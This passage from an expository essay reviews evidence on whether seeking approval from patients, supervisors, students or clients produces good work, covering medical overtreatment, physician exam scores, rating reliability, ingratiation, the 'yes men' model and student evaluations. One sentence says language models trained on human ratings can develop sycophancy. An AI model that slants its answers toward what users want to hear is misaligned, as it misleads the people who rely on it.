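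Useless scans for back pain are hard to count. Most people with new back pain get better without a scan, but a scan makes sense if the doctor suspects cancer or a damaged nerve. A broad rule that counts every scan of a patient whose claim lists back pain will catch nearly all the useless scans, along with many useful ones. A narrower rule might leave out everyone with a history of cancer, an injury or signs of nerve damage, and count only scans in the first six weeks. Nearly all the scans it catches will be useless, but it will miss useless scans done later.

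In *Measuring Low-Value Care in Medicare* (2014), Aaron Schwartz and colleagues applied both kinds of rule to 26 services. Under the broad rules, 42% of Medicare patients received at least one low-value service in 2009, and these services accounted for 2.7% of spending. Under the narrow rules, the figures were 25% of patients and 0.6% of spending. Estimated spending on low-value care was thus more than four times as high under the broad rules, for the same doctors and patients.

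Later estimates are similar in scale. John Mafi and colleagues looked at 32 low-value services and found that the share of traditional Medicare patients who received at least one fell from 36.3% in 2014 to 33.6% in 2018. In 2025 David Kim and Mark Fendrick estimated that 47 low-value services cost Medicare about $3.6 billion a year, roughly 1% of the traditional programme's spending on hospital and medical care.

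A patient is therefore quite likely to receive some useless service in a given year, but the services on these lists account for little of the spending. The lists are short, though, and cover only services that experts agree are useless and that researchers can identify from claims. They will rarely include a hospital stay that lasts two days too long, or an operation on a patient who would have done as well with exercises.

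### Regional variation

Comparing regions can reveal wasteful care that isn't on any list of low-value services. In 2003 Elliott Fisher and colleagues published two studies of Medicare patients with hip fractures, colorectal cancer and heart attacks. Patients in the highest-spending fifth of American regions received about 60% more care than those in the lowest-spending fifth. Fenton and colleagues summarise the results: patients in the high-intensity regions were more satisfied with some aspects of their care, but the quality was no better and more of them died.

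Regional variation in spending does not by itself prove that the United States could save a great deal of money by treating everyone as the cheaper regions did, though many people concluded that it could. People in one region may be sicker than people in another, or may want more treatment. Records can hide differences in health, because doctors who order more tests find more diseases, which makes their patients look sicker on paper. Even if two regions have identical patients, the cheaper one may be treating too few of them. An earlier study by the economists who compared hospitals through ambulances applied the same method to spending. Patients whom chance sent to more expensive hospitals were less likely to die within a year, so at least some of the extra spending in emergencies seems to improve survival.

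In *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care* (2016), Amy Finkelstein, Matthew Gentzkow and Heidi Williams followed Medicare patients who moved, to separate the effects of patients and places on the use of care. Suppose a woman moves from a region where the average patient costs $8,000 a year to one where the average is $12,000. Her costs should stay about the same if her own health and wishes determine her care, but jump by $4,000 if the place does. Soon after moving, patients' use of care shifted toward the new region's average by about half the difference between the two regions. The economists attribute 40% to 50% of the variation between regions to patients and the rest to places.

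The patients' half includes how ill people are, so it does not measure how far doctors give in to patients. In *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences* (2019), David Cutler, Jonathan Skinner, Ariel Dora Stern and David Wennberg looked at patients' wishes directly. They asked patients what care they would want in various situations, and asked doctors how they would treat imaginary patients with heart disease. Some doctors consistently recommended more intensive treatment than guidelines supported, and others leaned towards comfort care for the very ill. Doctors' beliefs explained much more of the difference in spending between regions than patients' wishes, which explained little. The economists estimate that beliefs unsupported by clinical evidence account for 35% of Medicare spending at the end of life and 12% overall. These estimates rest on answers to hypothetical cases, and people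 may want something different once they are ill.

The European cough study shows that approval does little to correct such differences. Doctors prescribed antibiotics to 79% of patients in Milan and 18% in Barcelona, though patients in the two cities reported the same typical severity of symptoms. Symptoms took a median of 11 days to clear in Milan and nine and a half in Barcelona, and 94% of patients in Milan and 95% in Barcelona were satisfied. A doctor in either city who relied on patients' satisfaction would have seen no reason to prescribe differently.

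### A patient with nothing to treat

Claims and regional averages can't show for certain what any one patient needed. Felix Gottschalk, Wanda Mimra and Christian Waibel removed most of that doubt in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, a field experiment published in 2020. They sent the same healthy test patient to 180 dentists in and around Zurich. He had a shallow patch of decay confined to the enamel, and Swiss guidelines said dentists should leave it alone.

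Twenty-eight percent of the dentists recommended treatment the patient didn't need, and their recommendations varied widely. Dentists with shorter waiting times were more likely to recommend treatment, which suggests that some were filling empty appointments. Dentists recommended unnecessary treatment less often when the patient appeared to have higher social status, at least when he gave no sign of having researched his case.

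The patient had not asked for a filling, so a wish to please him is a poor explanation for the bad advice. Some of the 28% may have sincerely believed in treating early. The other 72% turned down easy money from a man who would probably never have found out. A wish to please him is also a poor explanation for their honesty, since he could not tell good advice from bad. Training, conscience or fear of the authorities may have kept them honest, but the experiment does not show which.

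### How much of the shortfall comes from pleasing patients

It is fair to call these professionals "mostly competent" if that means that nearly three in four dentists gave a healthy patient correct advice, or that doctors avoided harmful and pointless care about nine times in ten on the 2003 indicators. The phrase is generous to doctors who delivered 55% of the care their patients should have had. These figures measure different things, so it makes no sense to average them, but they rule out both the view that patients are at the mercy of flatterers and the view that professional work is reliably good.

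No study has measured how many of the failures come from pleasing patients, how many from payment and how many from mistaken belief. Pleasing patients probably explains few of the omissions, which are the largest part of the shortfall. Doctors forget things, run out of time or do not know the latest advice. There may be exceptions where patients do not welcome good care, since a doctor who wants a pleasant appointment has a reason to avoid subjects such as drinking. Fenton and colleagues note that doctors have to raise subjects that disturb patients, including substance abuse, and alcohol dependence had the lowest score in the 2003 study.

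The evidence that doctors give unnecessary treatments to win approval is strongest for antibiotics and other things that patients commonly hope for. Even there, doctors seem to respond largely to their own guesses about what patients want, which are often wrong. For expensive hospital care, the evidence suggests that doctors' beliefs matter more than patients' wishes. Payment influences some dentists with unfilled appointments, but one experiment in one city cannot show how much unnecessary treatment across medicine is due to payment, and many doctors earn a salary that does not rise with each treatment. Fear of lawsuits also leads doctors to order tests that neither they nor their patients particularly want.

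These causes are also hard to separate. A doctor who is paid for each scan, and whose patients are grateful for it, may come to believe sincerely in scans, much as earlier doctors believed in bleeding. Cutler and his colleagues would then attribute to belief an effect that began with payment or approval, so their small estimate for the effect of patients' wishes may understate how much patients' approval has influenced doctors over their careers.

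## Medical training before patients become the judges

Doctors spend years learning medicine from examiners and supervisors who know far more than patients do, before patients can choose or rate them. A defender of the argument from professionals might say that approval does so little harm because doctors first acquire their skill against known answers, and only later depend on what patients think of them. If so, their good work is due to the training, and the most one can say for approval is that it does not undo the training's effects.

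### From examinations to patients

An American doctor goes to medical school and takes the US Medical Licensing Examination, a three-step test that state boards use to decide who may practise. A question about the right drug for a heart attack has a set answer, so a student's mark doesn't depend on the examiner's approval. Such tests are the nearest human counterpart to the verifiable rewards that developers use to train AI systems.

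New doctors then enter residency, usually three to six years of specialist training in which they treat patients under supervision. If a resident orders a dose that would be dangerous for someone with failing kidneys, a senior doctor can correct it the same day. The patient could not correct the dose and might have thanked the resident for prescribing it. The supervision seems to work. *A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes* reports that patients treated by well-supervised residents mostly did about as well as those treated by senior doctors.

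Each training programme also rates its residents twice a year on "milestones" in areas including medical knowledge, patient care, communication and professionalism. At the end of residency, nearly all American specialists in internal medicine take a certification examination. After that they treat patients without supervision.

### Examination scores and supervisors' ratings

A milestone rating is a kind of approval, though it comes from experts who have watched the doctor at work. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) compared these ratings with examination scores as predictors of what later happened to patients. The study followed 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, doctors who look after patients on hospital wards, through 455,120 hospital stays by Medicare patients between 2017 and 2019.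 Half of the patients were 79 or older. The patient died within seven days of admission in 3.5% of stays, and 5.6% led to a readmission within seven days. The researchers compared doctors within the same hospital, so that working in a poor hospital would not make a doctor look worse, and adjusted for patients' characteristics and doctors' experience.

Patients of doctors in the top quarter of examination scores had a seven-day death rate 8.0% lower than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 13.0%), or roughly three fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. They also had 9.3% fewer readmissions within seven days. The advantage was smaller at 30 days, when deaths were only 3.5% lower and readmissions did not differ clearly. High scorers called in specialists slightly more often, but did not keep patients in hospital longer.

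Supervisors' ratings predicted none of these outcomes. Patients of doctors with high overall ratings had a seven-day death rate 2.7% higher than patients of doctors with low ratings, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from 5.2% lower to 10.6% higher, so the ratings may have some small value that the study missed. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which sets the examination, points out in *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) that even the rating for medical knowledge, which was meant to measure the same thing as the examination, did not predict outcomes.

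Supervisors do notice how much residents know. *Correlations among evaluation systems of US internal medicine residents* (Hussaini and Milligan, 2016) describes research in which ratings of medical knowledge correlated with certification scores. But the ratings may be too coarse, or standards may differ too much between programmes, to identify the doctors whose patients are more likely to survive.

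Supervisors' ratings of new doctors predict patients' approval better than patients' survival. Chen, Mylod and colleagues (2025), in *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice*, linked the ratings of 1,349 new doctors to 87,885 patient surveys from their first year of practice. Doctors whom supervisors had rated highly for communication got the best possible overall rating from 83.2% of patients, compared with 79.7% for the others. The study in which ratings did not predict survival covered different specialties and different parts of the ratings, so the contrast may not be as sharp as it looks.

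None of this proves that studying for an examination saves lives, because doctors who score high may have been clever or careful anyway. The study also can't show how much training matters overall, because all of these doctors had trained. Even a score in the bottom quarter was a passing grade, according to Medical Xpress' *New analysis links resident physicians' exam scores to patient survival* (2024). Untrained doctors would presumably have done much worse.

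Gray and some of his colleagues work for ABIM, which has an interest in showing that its examination is useful. The evidence on the licensing examination also comes from an interested organization. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) carried out their study, *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, within the National Board of Medical Examiners, which holds the scores. They used records of 150,907 patients in Pennsylvania with heart attacks, pneumonia and three other serious conditions. When a doctor's score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a patient dying in hospital were 6% lower. They also estimated that about 5% of the variation in patients' likelihood of dying lay between doctors and 12% between hospitals, so where a doctor works may matter more than the doctor's own ability.

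### Where obstetricians train

Examinations test only part of what a doctor learns. David Asch and colleagues looked for the effects of supervised practice by comparing obstetricians from different residency programmes. They used records of 4.9 million births in Florida and New York between 1992 and 2007, attended by 4,124 obstetricians from 107 programmes, to count serious complications for the mother, such as infections, heavy bleeding and severe tears. *Evaluating Residency Programs by Whether They Produce Good Doctors* (Asch, 2009) summarises their results.

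The researchers ranked the programmes by their graduates' complication rates and divided them into fifths. After adjustment for the mothers' health, the doctors' experience and other factors, women's risk of a major complication was 10.3% with a graduate of the best fifth of programmes and 13.6% with a graduate of the worst, a difference of 33 women per 1,000 births. Programmes whose graduates had low rates of one complication generally had low rates of the others too, so the ranking is less likely to be due to chance.

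Good programmes may simply attract good students. To check, the researchers adjusted for the obstetricians' licensing scores, which were available for 74% of them and which most had earned near the start of residency. The adjustment hardly changed the ranking. Asch suggests that either residency matters more than what students bring to it, or the licensing examination does not measure the talents that make a good obstetrician. The second is quite possible, since delivering a baby takes manual skill and quick judgement that a question about drugs would not test.

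The differences between obstetricians last a long time. *The Production of and Market for New Physicians' Skill* (Epstein, Nicholson and Asch, 2013) followed 1,864 obstetricians in the same two states from the end of residency. At least 15 years later, doctors who had been in the best quarter in their first year still had clearly lower complication rates than those who had been in the worst quarter. The gap narrowed over time, as one would expect if luck had affected the first year's results.

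But doctors may owe some of this lasting advantage to their hospitals. When the economists allowed for where each doctor had started work, first-year performance accounted for only 2% to 11% of the explained variation, and the first hospital for 58% to 76%. Most of the doctors never moved, so they usually still worked at their first hospital, and a good hospital provides skilled midwives, nurses and anaesthetists throughout a doctor's career. The obstetric evidence therefore supports a broader claim than the one about early training, namely that good results come from trained people in good surroundings.

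Obstetricians with better records attracted more deliveries, but the link was weak in their early years and grew only as their records lengthened. Yet new obstetricians' complication rates fell by about 0.18 percentage points a year relative to those of established doctors. Practice is a likelier explanation for that early improvement than the prospect of more patients, because better results brought in so few of them at that stage.

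### When practice teaches

Practice does not always teach. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that expert judgement is often wrong, while Gary Klein studied experts who were impressively right. They expected to disagree when they wrote a paper together, but found that they mostly agreed about when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, treat skilled intuition as a kind of recognition: something in the situation calls up a similar case from memory, and with it the answer. They set two conditions:

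1. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable clues to what is going on or what will happen next.
2. The expert must have had the chance to learn those clues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions, because the signs they rely on are real and they soon learn whether they were right. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Researchers asked them about particular babies and identified the signs they were using. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

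Long-term political forecasters lack reliable clues because history is too complex to predict decades ahead, and they wait years to discover their mistakes. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's finding that highly educated specialists did no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. The specialists may still have felt sure of themselves, but confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound.

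Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. Recoveries after bloodletting misled doctors in a similar way.

These conditions help explain what doctors can learn from approval. A patient's gratitude is quick and clear, but it is mostly about what the patient could see. A doctor who learns from it will get better at explaining things and putting people at ease, but won't learn much about choosing drugs unless patients can feel the difference.

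A single profession can contain both sound and unsound judgement. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. An obstetrician usually knows within hours whether a mother is bleeding too heavily, but a family doctor who prescribes a pill for high blood pressure never finds out which patients would otherwise have had a stroke.

Some of the evidence for expertise is itself a form of approval. Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by asking the experts' colleagues. The nurses are a stronger example than most because a blood test could confirm what they sensed.

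### Years in practice

Early training may not be enough to keep doctors good after they leave it. *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) reviewed 62 sets of results on doctors' age or years in practice. In 32 of them, older or more experienced doctors did worse on every measure, and in 13 more they did worse on some measures. Thirteen found no relation, two found that performance rose and then fell, and two found any lasting improvement.

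Knowledge was the clearest case. All 12 studies that tested it found that older doctors, or those longer in practice, knew less. In one survey about heart attacks, doctors under 40 were more likely to believe in treatments that trials had shown to save lives, and less likely to believe in ones that trials had discredited, such as giving lidocaine as a precaution. Some older doctors had presumably learned answers that were right, or seemed right, when they trained, so they had not necessarily forgotten anything.

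Fewer studies have looked at whether patients lived. Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues (2017), in *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US*, examined 736,537 admissions under 18,854 hospitalists. Hospitalists work in shifts, so patients mostly get whoever is on duty. Patients of older and younger doctors were about equally ill. Within the same hospital, 10.8% of patients with doctors under 40 died within 30 days, rising to 12.1% for those with doctors aged 60 or over. If age were the cause, one more patient would die for every 77 treated by the oldest group instead of the youngest.

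But there was no such rise among doctors who treated more than about 200 hospital patients a year. Among those who treated fewer than 90, each extra ten years of the doctor's age was associated with 19% higher odds that a patient died. Frequent practice may keep skills fresh. Doctors whose skills are failing may also leave the busiest jobs, or older hospitalists may have been trained less well for this work, since the specialty began only in the 1990s. Tsugawa and colleagues could not separate the effects of ageing from differences in training, because they did not follow the same doctors through their careers.

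*Association between surgeon age and postoperative complications/mortality* pooled earlier studies and found that patients of older surgeons had about 14% higher mortality than patients of middle-aged surgeons, but no clear difference in major complications.

Obstetricians seem to be an exception, since they went on improving for about a decade after training. Their work gives them plenty of practice and quick feedback. Knowledge of new treatments is more likely to go stale, because a patient on an outdated drug seldom knows a better one exists. Doctors seem to keep their skills longer when they can see their mistakes in the work itself than when they depend on patients to point them out.

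No study has observed doctors guided only by approval. After training, they still have colleagues, hospital rules and often further examinations. Since 2022, ABIM has let certified doctors answer up to 30 questions every three months, with immediate feedback on each answer. ABIM (2025) reports that patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter had 8% lower seven-day mortality than patients of those in the bottom quarter. The deaths occurred in the two years before the doctors took part, so the scores identify better doctors but do not show that answering the questions improved them. The continued testing suggests that the profession does not trust early training to last a whole career.

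### Knowing the right answer

A doctor who knows the right treatment may still recommend another. The telemedicine doctors had been taught why antibiotics would not help bronchitis, but some still prescribed them. The Zurich dentists who recommended needless treatment were also qualified, and an exam would probably not have caught them. A dentist gains nothing by recommending a needless filling in an exam, so he has good reason to answer correctly, even if he might later recommend one to a patient when he has an empty appointment to fill.

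Training also passes on the teachers' mistakes. An examiner in the 1820s would presumably have marked bleeding as the correct treatment for pneumonia, and the best students would then have bled their patients. The Philadelphia physician who kept bleeding a woman for an inflamed eye did so on his old professor's advice. Today's certification scores probably predict survival because many of the correct answers come from the kind of comparison that Louis and Dietl attempted.

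## Employees rated by supervisors and teachers rated by students

Patients usually know far less about medicine than their doctors do, but supervisors have often done their employees' jobs and can watch them work. Approval should therefore track good work more closely in an ordinary workplace than in a doctor's office. Researchers can test this in jobs where they can count what people produce, such as sales or repairs.

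### Ratings and output

In *On the Interchangeability of Objective and Subjective Measures of Employee Performance* (1995), William Bommer and colleagues pooled studies that had both supervisors' ratings and objective measures such as output, and found a correlation of about 0.39 between the two. A correlation of 0 would mean that ratings are no help in guessing output, and 1 that the two rise and fall exactly together. Robert Heneman had pooled studies in 1986 and found a correlation of 0.27.

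To see what 0.39 means, suppose that a supervisor rates one employee above another. If ratings and output both follow a bell curve, the chance that the higher-rated employee also produces more is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

where r is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. For r = 0.39 the chance is about 63%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Or suppose that warehouse workers pack 100 boxes a day on average, with a standard deviation of 15. Workers whose ratings are one standard deviation above average will pack about 106.

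Real supervisors probably identify the more productive of two employees a little less often than the 63% implied by Bommer and colleagues' correlation of 0.39 between ratings and output. Bommer and colleagues corrected that correlation for random measurement error, so it estimates how closely ratings would follow output if both measures were perfectly reliable. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* found that two supervisors' overall ratings of the same employees correlate at only 0.52, which by the same formula means they agree about which of two employees is better roughly two times in three. Allowing for this unreliability lowers the correlation with output to about 0.28, and the chance that one supervisor's rating picks out the more productive employee to about 59%.

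Still, ratings contain real information. Hoffman, Nathan and Holden (1991) studied 212 maintenance, mechanic and field service workers who had taken five tests of cognitive ability. The combined test score predicted supervisors' ratings about as well as it predicted how much work the employees did. Bommer and colleagues also found that ratings and objective measures agreed much better when both measured the same thing. A supervisor can probably say which mechanic finishes more repairs, but if asked who is the better mechanic, the supervisor may consider many other things.

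### How much of a rating comes from the rater

Supervisors differ in what they notice, whom they like and how generously they rate. Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, estimated how much these differences affect scores, using two sets of ratings covering 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates had rated each manager on three aspects of performance, and the managers had also rated themselves.

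With so many raters, the researchers could separate what people agreed on from what was peculiar to one of them. If one boss gives Maria high marks for everything but her other boss and her colleagues do not, the high marks probably have more to do with that boss than with Maria. Raters' individual tendencies like this accounted for 62% of the variation in one set of ratings and 53% in the other. The managers' performance accounted for only 21% and 25%, and most of the rest was random error.

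These ratings were meant to help managers improve. Bosses might rate more carefully, or more leniently, when a rating decides someone's pay. The study also had no separate measure of the managers' work, so its estimate of their performance depends on agreement among raters. If all seven raters admired a manager for the same bad reason, the analysis would count their admiration as performance.

*Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* disputes part of this analysis. It argues that earlier models had hidden the views shared by people in the same position, such as bosses, who see things that subordinates do not. Once the model allowed for these shared views, they explained more of the variation in ratings than researchers had thought, and general performance explained even less.

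### What a count of output misses

A defender of ratings can reply that output is a poor standard to judge them by. A saleswoman might sell less than anyone else in her shop because she spends her afternoons training new staff and calming angry customers. Her manager may well be right to rate her highly. If so, comparing ratings with sales would make a good judgement look like a mistake, and a correlation of 0.39 would understate what ratings are worth.

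Viswesvaran and Ones, in *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance*, distinguish assigned tasks from other parts of job performance, such as helping colleagues. *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space* argues that people in different positions may disagree about someone's work because they have different and perhaps equally valid views of it. For example, a colleague may know who actually wrote the finished report that the boss reads.

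Supervisors may give people credit for teamwork that sales figures miss, which probably explains some of the gap between ratings and output. But this doesn't easily explain why two supervisors of the same person often disagree, since they should mostly notice the same teamwork. Each may see a different part of the work, but then each rating covers only that part.

There is also no obvious way to check how much a rating reflects good judgement. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) points out that there is no ultimate standard of job performance against which to test the measures. A manager who praises an employee's teamwork may be responding to help the employee gave colleagues or only to help the manager received. Asking the manager again cannot settle whether the approval tracks good work.

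### Flattery

Employees can try to raise their ratings without improving their work. They can flatter their evaluators, agree with them or do them favours in order to be liked, which psychologists call ingratiation. Gordon pooled the research in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* and found that ingratiation has a small positive effect on performance evaluations and a clearly larger one on liking. The effect depends partly on the tactic and on how transparent it is.

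In a 2003 meta-analysis by Chad Higgins and colleagues, the correlation between ingratiation and outcomes such as ratings was 0.33 in laboratory studies and 0.21 in real organizations. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.21 means that the more ingratiating of two employees does better about 57% of the time, close to the 59% for the more productive one. The comparison is rough because the studies differ and some of the outcomes were interview ratings or pay. The workplace correlation may also partly reflect pleasant people who are good at their jobs.

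These reviews measured how others judged and rewarded people who ingratiated themselves, so they cannot show how much work those people did. An experiment with Chinese civil servants, *Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*, comes closer to showing this. Each civil servant worked under two supervisors, and the researchers randomly chose one to do the evaluation. They told some civil servants which supervisor it would be and did not tell the others.

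Civil servants who knew which of their two supervisors would evaluate them got better assessments from that supervisor than from the other, partly because they shifted their effort to tasks the evaluator cared about and could see. Those who didn't know who would evaluate them did better work overall, at least according to their colleagues. Colleagues' judgements are also a kind of approval, but the civil servants had less to gain by seeking it. Those who sought their evaluator's approval were still working, but they put some of their effort into the wrong tasks.

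### Agreeing with the manager

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that a sensible firm can end up paying workers to agree with their managers, even if no manager enjoys flattery. For example, a firm might ask an analyst to forecast unit sales of a new product. It wants to reward careful research but can't wait years for the true figure before paying him. His manager has a rough estimate of her own, so the firm pays him more when his report comes close to hers.

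The scheme works well if the analyst has no idea what the manager thinks. The manager's estimate is probably near the truth, so the analyst has the best chance of matching it by researching the question carefully and reporting what he finds.

Suppose an employee's research suggests sales of 100,000 units, but he hears that his manager expects 200,000. To earn his bonus, he has to predict her estimate, not the sales. If he is sure of what he heard, he will report 200,000, which he could have done without any research. If he thinks the rumour and his research are equally good guides to her estimate, he will report 150,000. The manager can't easily correct for this, because she doesn't know what he has heard. She may even take his report as independent support for her view.

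The payment that makes the analyst do the research also gives him a reason to slant the result. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay and accept less effort in return for honest reports. Managers in such firms will also tend to make more decisions themselves, since they learn less from their subordinates. Language models trained on human ratings can develop a similar tendency, called sycophancy.

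Block's (2001) *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"* objects that firms which reward yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the real problem is in government, where no market corrects it. Competition may well punish a firm whose managers like agreement for its own sake. But in Prendergast's model the firm has already chosen the best arrangement it can find, and its competitors have the same difficulty judging their own analysts, so they would not necessarily drive it out of business.

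The model applies only when the firm has no better basis for pay than the manager's evaluation. If the firm could wait for the sales figures, it would pay the analyst for being right, and he would have no reason to care what his manager expected.

### Calculus at the Air Force Academy

Researchers who study employees have trouble separating good work from favourable circumstances. A manager may give a favourite the richest sales territory, and the favourite will then sell more. Research on professors has a similar problem, because able students may seek out certain professors. The US Air Force Academy avoids this by assigning students to professors at random.

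Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used the records of 10,534 students who attended the academy between 2000 and 2007. Every student takes about 30 core courses, each taught in sections of about 20 students. The registrar's program spreads women and recruited male athletes evenly across a course's sections and otherwise assigns students without regard to ability or professor. Carrell and West compared each section with 10,000 randomly drawn ones and found almost no evidence that anyone had interfered with the assignments.

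All professors of a core course follow the same syllabus and give the same exams at the same time. In mathematics, one professor marks the first question for every student, another marks the second, and so on. Professors of introductory calculus set no quizzes or assignments of their own, so they could not raise their students' grades by marking leniently.

Students then take courses that build on calculus, including a second calculus course, physics and several kinds of engineering. Students in every major must take them, again with professors assigned at random. Carrell and West could therefore estimate how much each calculus professor improved students' results in calculus and in the later courses.

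Students of highly rated professors did better in calculus but worse afterwards. The table gives results for four of the six survey questions that the economists report. Each figure is the difference in a professor's effect on students, in standard deviations, associated with a one-point higher average rating.

| What students rated | Effect on calculus results | Effect on later courses |
|---|---|---|
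| Clear, well-organized instruction | +0.51 | −0.46 |
| Value of the professor's questions and problems | +0.70 | −0.59 |
| The professor's knowledge of the material | +0.56 | −0.44 |
| Amount learned in the course | +0.59 | −0.47 |

The last row is the hardest to reconcile with trusting ratings. Students who said they had learned a lot from a professor tended to do worse in later courses that built on the material. The professor who ranked last for students' results in later courses ranked sixth in student ratings and seventh for results in calculus.

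Students of professors with more than three years of teaching experience did worse in calculus than students of newer professors, but they did better later. Carrell and West can only guess at the reason. All the professors see the exam in advance, and newer ones may keep closely to what it covers, while experienced ones may teach more broadly. Students who find calculus easy may also form bad study habits, and those who get a disappointing grade may work harder the next year.

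The effects are small. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised students' calculus results by about 0.05 standard deviations, or less than half a percentage point, and their later results by a similar amount. A professor rated one point higher would lower later results by perhaps a fifth of a percentage point. The direct estimate of the link between a professor's effects on calculus and on later courses was slightly negative, but the true link could easily be zero. It is therefore safer to conclude that ratings failed to identify the professors who were best for later learning than that popular professors did serious harm. The 2008 version of the study supports this reading, since Carrell and West found only that ratings were poor predictors of later achievement across all the subjects it covered.

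Benton and Li (2019), in *Judging the Credibility of Quantitative Student Ratings of Instruction Research*, say that Carrell and West neither cited evidence for nor tested their opening claim that professors can inflate grades or cut content to win better ratings. Benton and Li worked at the IDEA Center, which has its own rating system, but their criticism is fair. The shared marking ruled out grade inflation in calculus, so the study cannot show that professors raised their ratings by grading easily. The criticism does not affect the main result, which comes from the random assignment and the later grades.

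The calculus exam was also a misleading measure of teaching. It was objective and every student took it under the same conditions, yet professors who raised scores on it did not reliably help their students later. Students were fairly good judges of what the exam measured, but they could not judge how well calculus would serve them in aeronautics, a course they had not yet taken.

### Ratings and learning at other universities

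To test whether students learn more from highly rated teachers, researchers usually compare sections of a large course that share a final exam. If they do, the sections that rate their teachers highest should also have the best exam results. In 1981 Peter Cohen pooled 68 such comparisons and found a correlation of 0.43 between ratings and exam results. Universities relied on his result for decades to defend student ratings.

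Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, found that Cohen had given a comparison of five sections the same weight as one of 75. Results from five sections are very unreliable. Two studies published in 1953, each of five sections of introductory psychology, found correlations of 0.89 and −0.80. With so few sections, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Journals are more likely to publish significant results, so the small studies that were published tended to report very high correlations. The largest study, with 190 sections, found a correlation of 0.04.

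Uttl and colleagues collected 97 comparisons of teachers' ratings with their students' exam results. The average correlation was 0.23, and it fell to about 0.12 when they corrected for the bias in small studies. Even that figure may be too high, because most universities let students choose their sections, and able students may both do well in exams and enjoy their classes. In the 34 comparisons that controlled for students' earlier knowledge or ability, the corrected correlation was about zero.

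| Correlation between ratings and exam results | Chance that the higher-rated of two teachers has the better exam results |
|---|---|
| 0.43 (Cohen) | 64% |
| 0.23 (all 97 comparisons) | 57% |
| 0.12 (corrected for small studies) | 54% |
| 0 (also allowing for ability) | 50% |

The step from 0.12 to zero is less certain than the others. The 34 comparisons averaged 0.16 before the correction for small studies, and 0.20 when the researchers left out two extreme results. Cohen's figure was clearly too high, but a weak positive link with exam results is still possible, and Carrell and West found one in calculus.

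Student ratings still have defenders. Linse (2017) complains that the academic press announces a fatal flaw in them every few years and that misinformation about them spreads easily among professors. Cook et al. (2024), by contrast, argue that ratings can give teachers a reason to teach badly.

Graf (2024), in *Making Sense of Today's Use of Student Evaluations of Teaching (SET)*, replies to a later article by Uttl and concedes most of its argument. He accepts that ratings do not measure learning, but says they are perfectly valid measures of satisfaction, which a university may reasonably track as a coffee shop does. He writes that higher grades raise ratings, just as candy or chocolates do, and he thinks universities have probably let grades rise and workloads fall for this reason. In his 35-year career he attended no faculty meetings about what students in a course should know or how to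 test it objectively, though in that time his university developed standardized tests for its professors on privacy, data security and bullying.

Students may also value things that no exam covers, much as a supervisor may value teamwork. For example, a good teacher can make them curious about a subject they had dreaded. Carrell and West cite research in which professors' ratings affected whether students dropped a course and whether they took more courses in the subject. Ratings may therefore be a fair guide to whether students want to continue with a subject, even if they don't measure well how much students have learned.

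### Good work under poor ratings

A low correlation between ratings and quality does not show that the work is bad. Suppose ten bakers all make excellent bread. Their loaves differ so little that their manager's ratings will depend mostly on how cheerful each baker is. The correlation between ratings and quality will be near zero, even though all the bread is excellent.

The calculus professors may have been in a similar position. They taught the same syllabus to capable students and differed little in their effects, so students could have rated them almost at random without much harm to their education. Supervisors' ratings of new doctors likewise failed to predict their patients' survival, though all of those doctors had passed their examinations.

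If a manager can't tell good bread from slightly worse bread, a baker's wish for a high rating probably isn't what makes the bread good. This example supports only the weak reading of the argument from professionals, that people can seek approval and still do good work.

Approval may affect work more than these correlations suggest, because the studies mostly cover people who have kept their jobs. A supervisor who cannot rank ten competent mechanics can still easily spot one who never turns up or leaves brakes disconnected. If the supervisor fires him in his first month, he may never appear in the data. The threat of dismissal may therefore prevent gross failures while doing little to improve the work of those who stay.

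## Financial advisers and their clients

The threat of dismissal improves work only if the person who can dismiss the worker can also recognise bad work. Clients choose their financial advisers and can leave them at any time, so advisers depend on approval at least as much as most employees do. But clients struggle to tell good advice from bad. Returns depend mostly on the market, the results of a retirement plan arrive decades later, and few people know what they would have earned with another adviser. Many advisers also charge no direct fee and earn their income from commissions on the funds they sell, which gives them a reason to recommend expensive ones.

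### How poor advice goes unnoticed

Suppose the market returns an average of 7% a year, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and an adviser's choice of funds costs the client 3 points a year. If returns follow a bell curve, the client's account will grow in about 61% of years, compared with 68% without the cost. A client who is pleased whenever the account grows will hardly notice the difference. But over 20 years, $100,000 grows to $387,000 at a steady 7% and only $219,000 at 4%.

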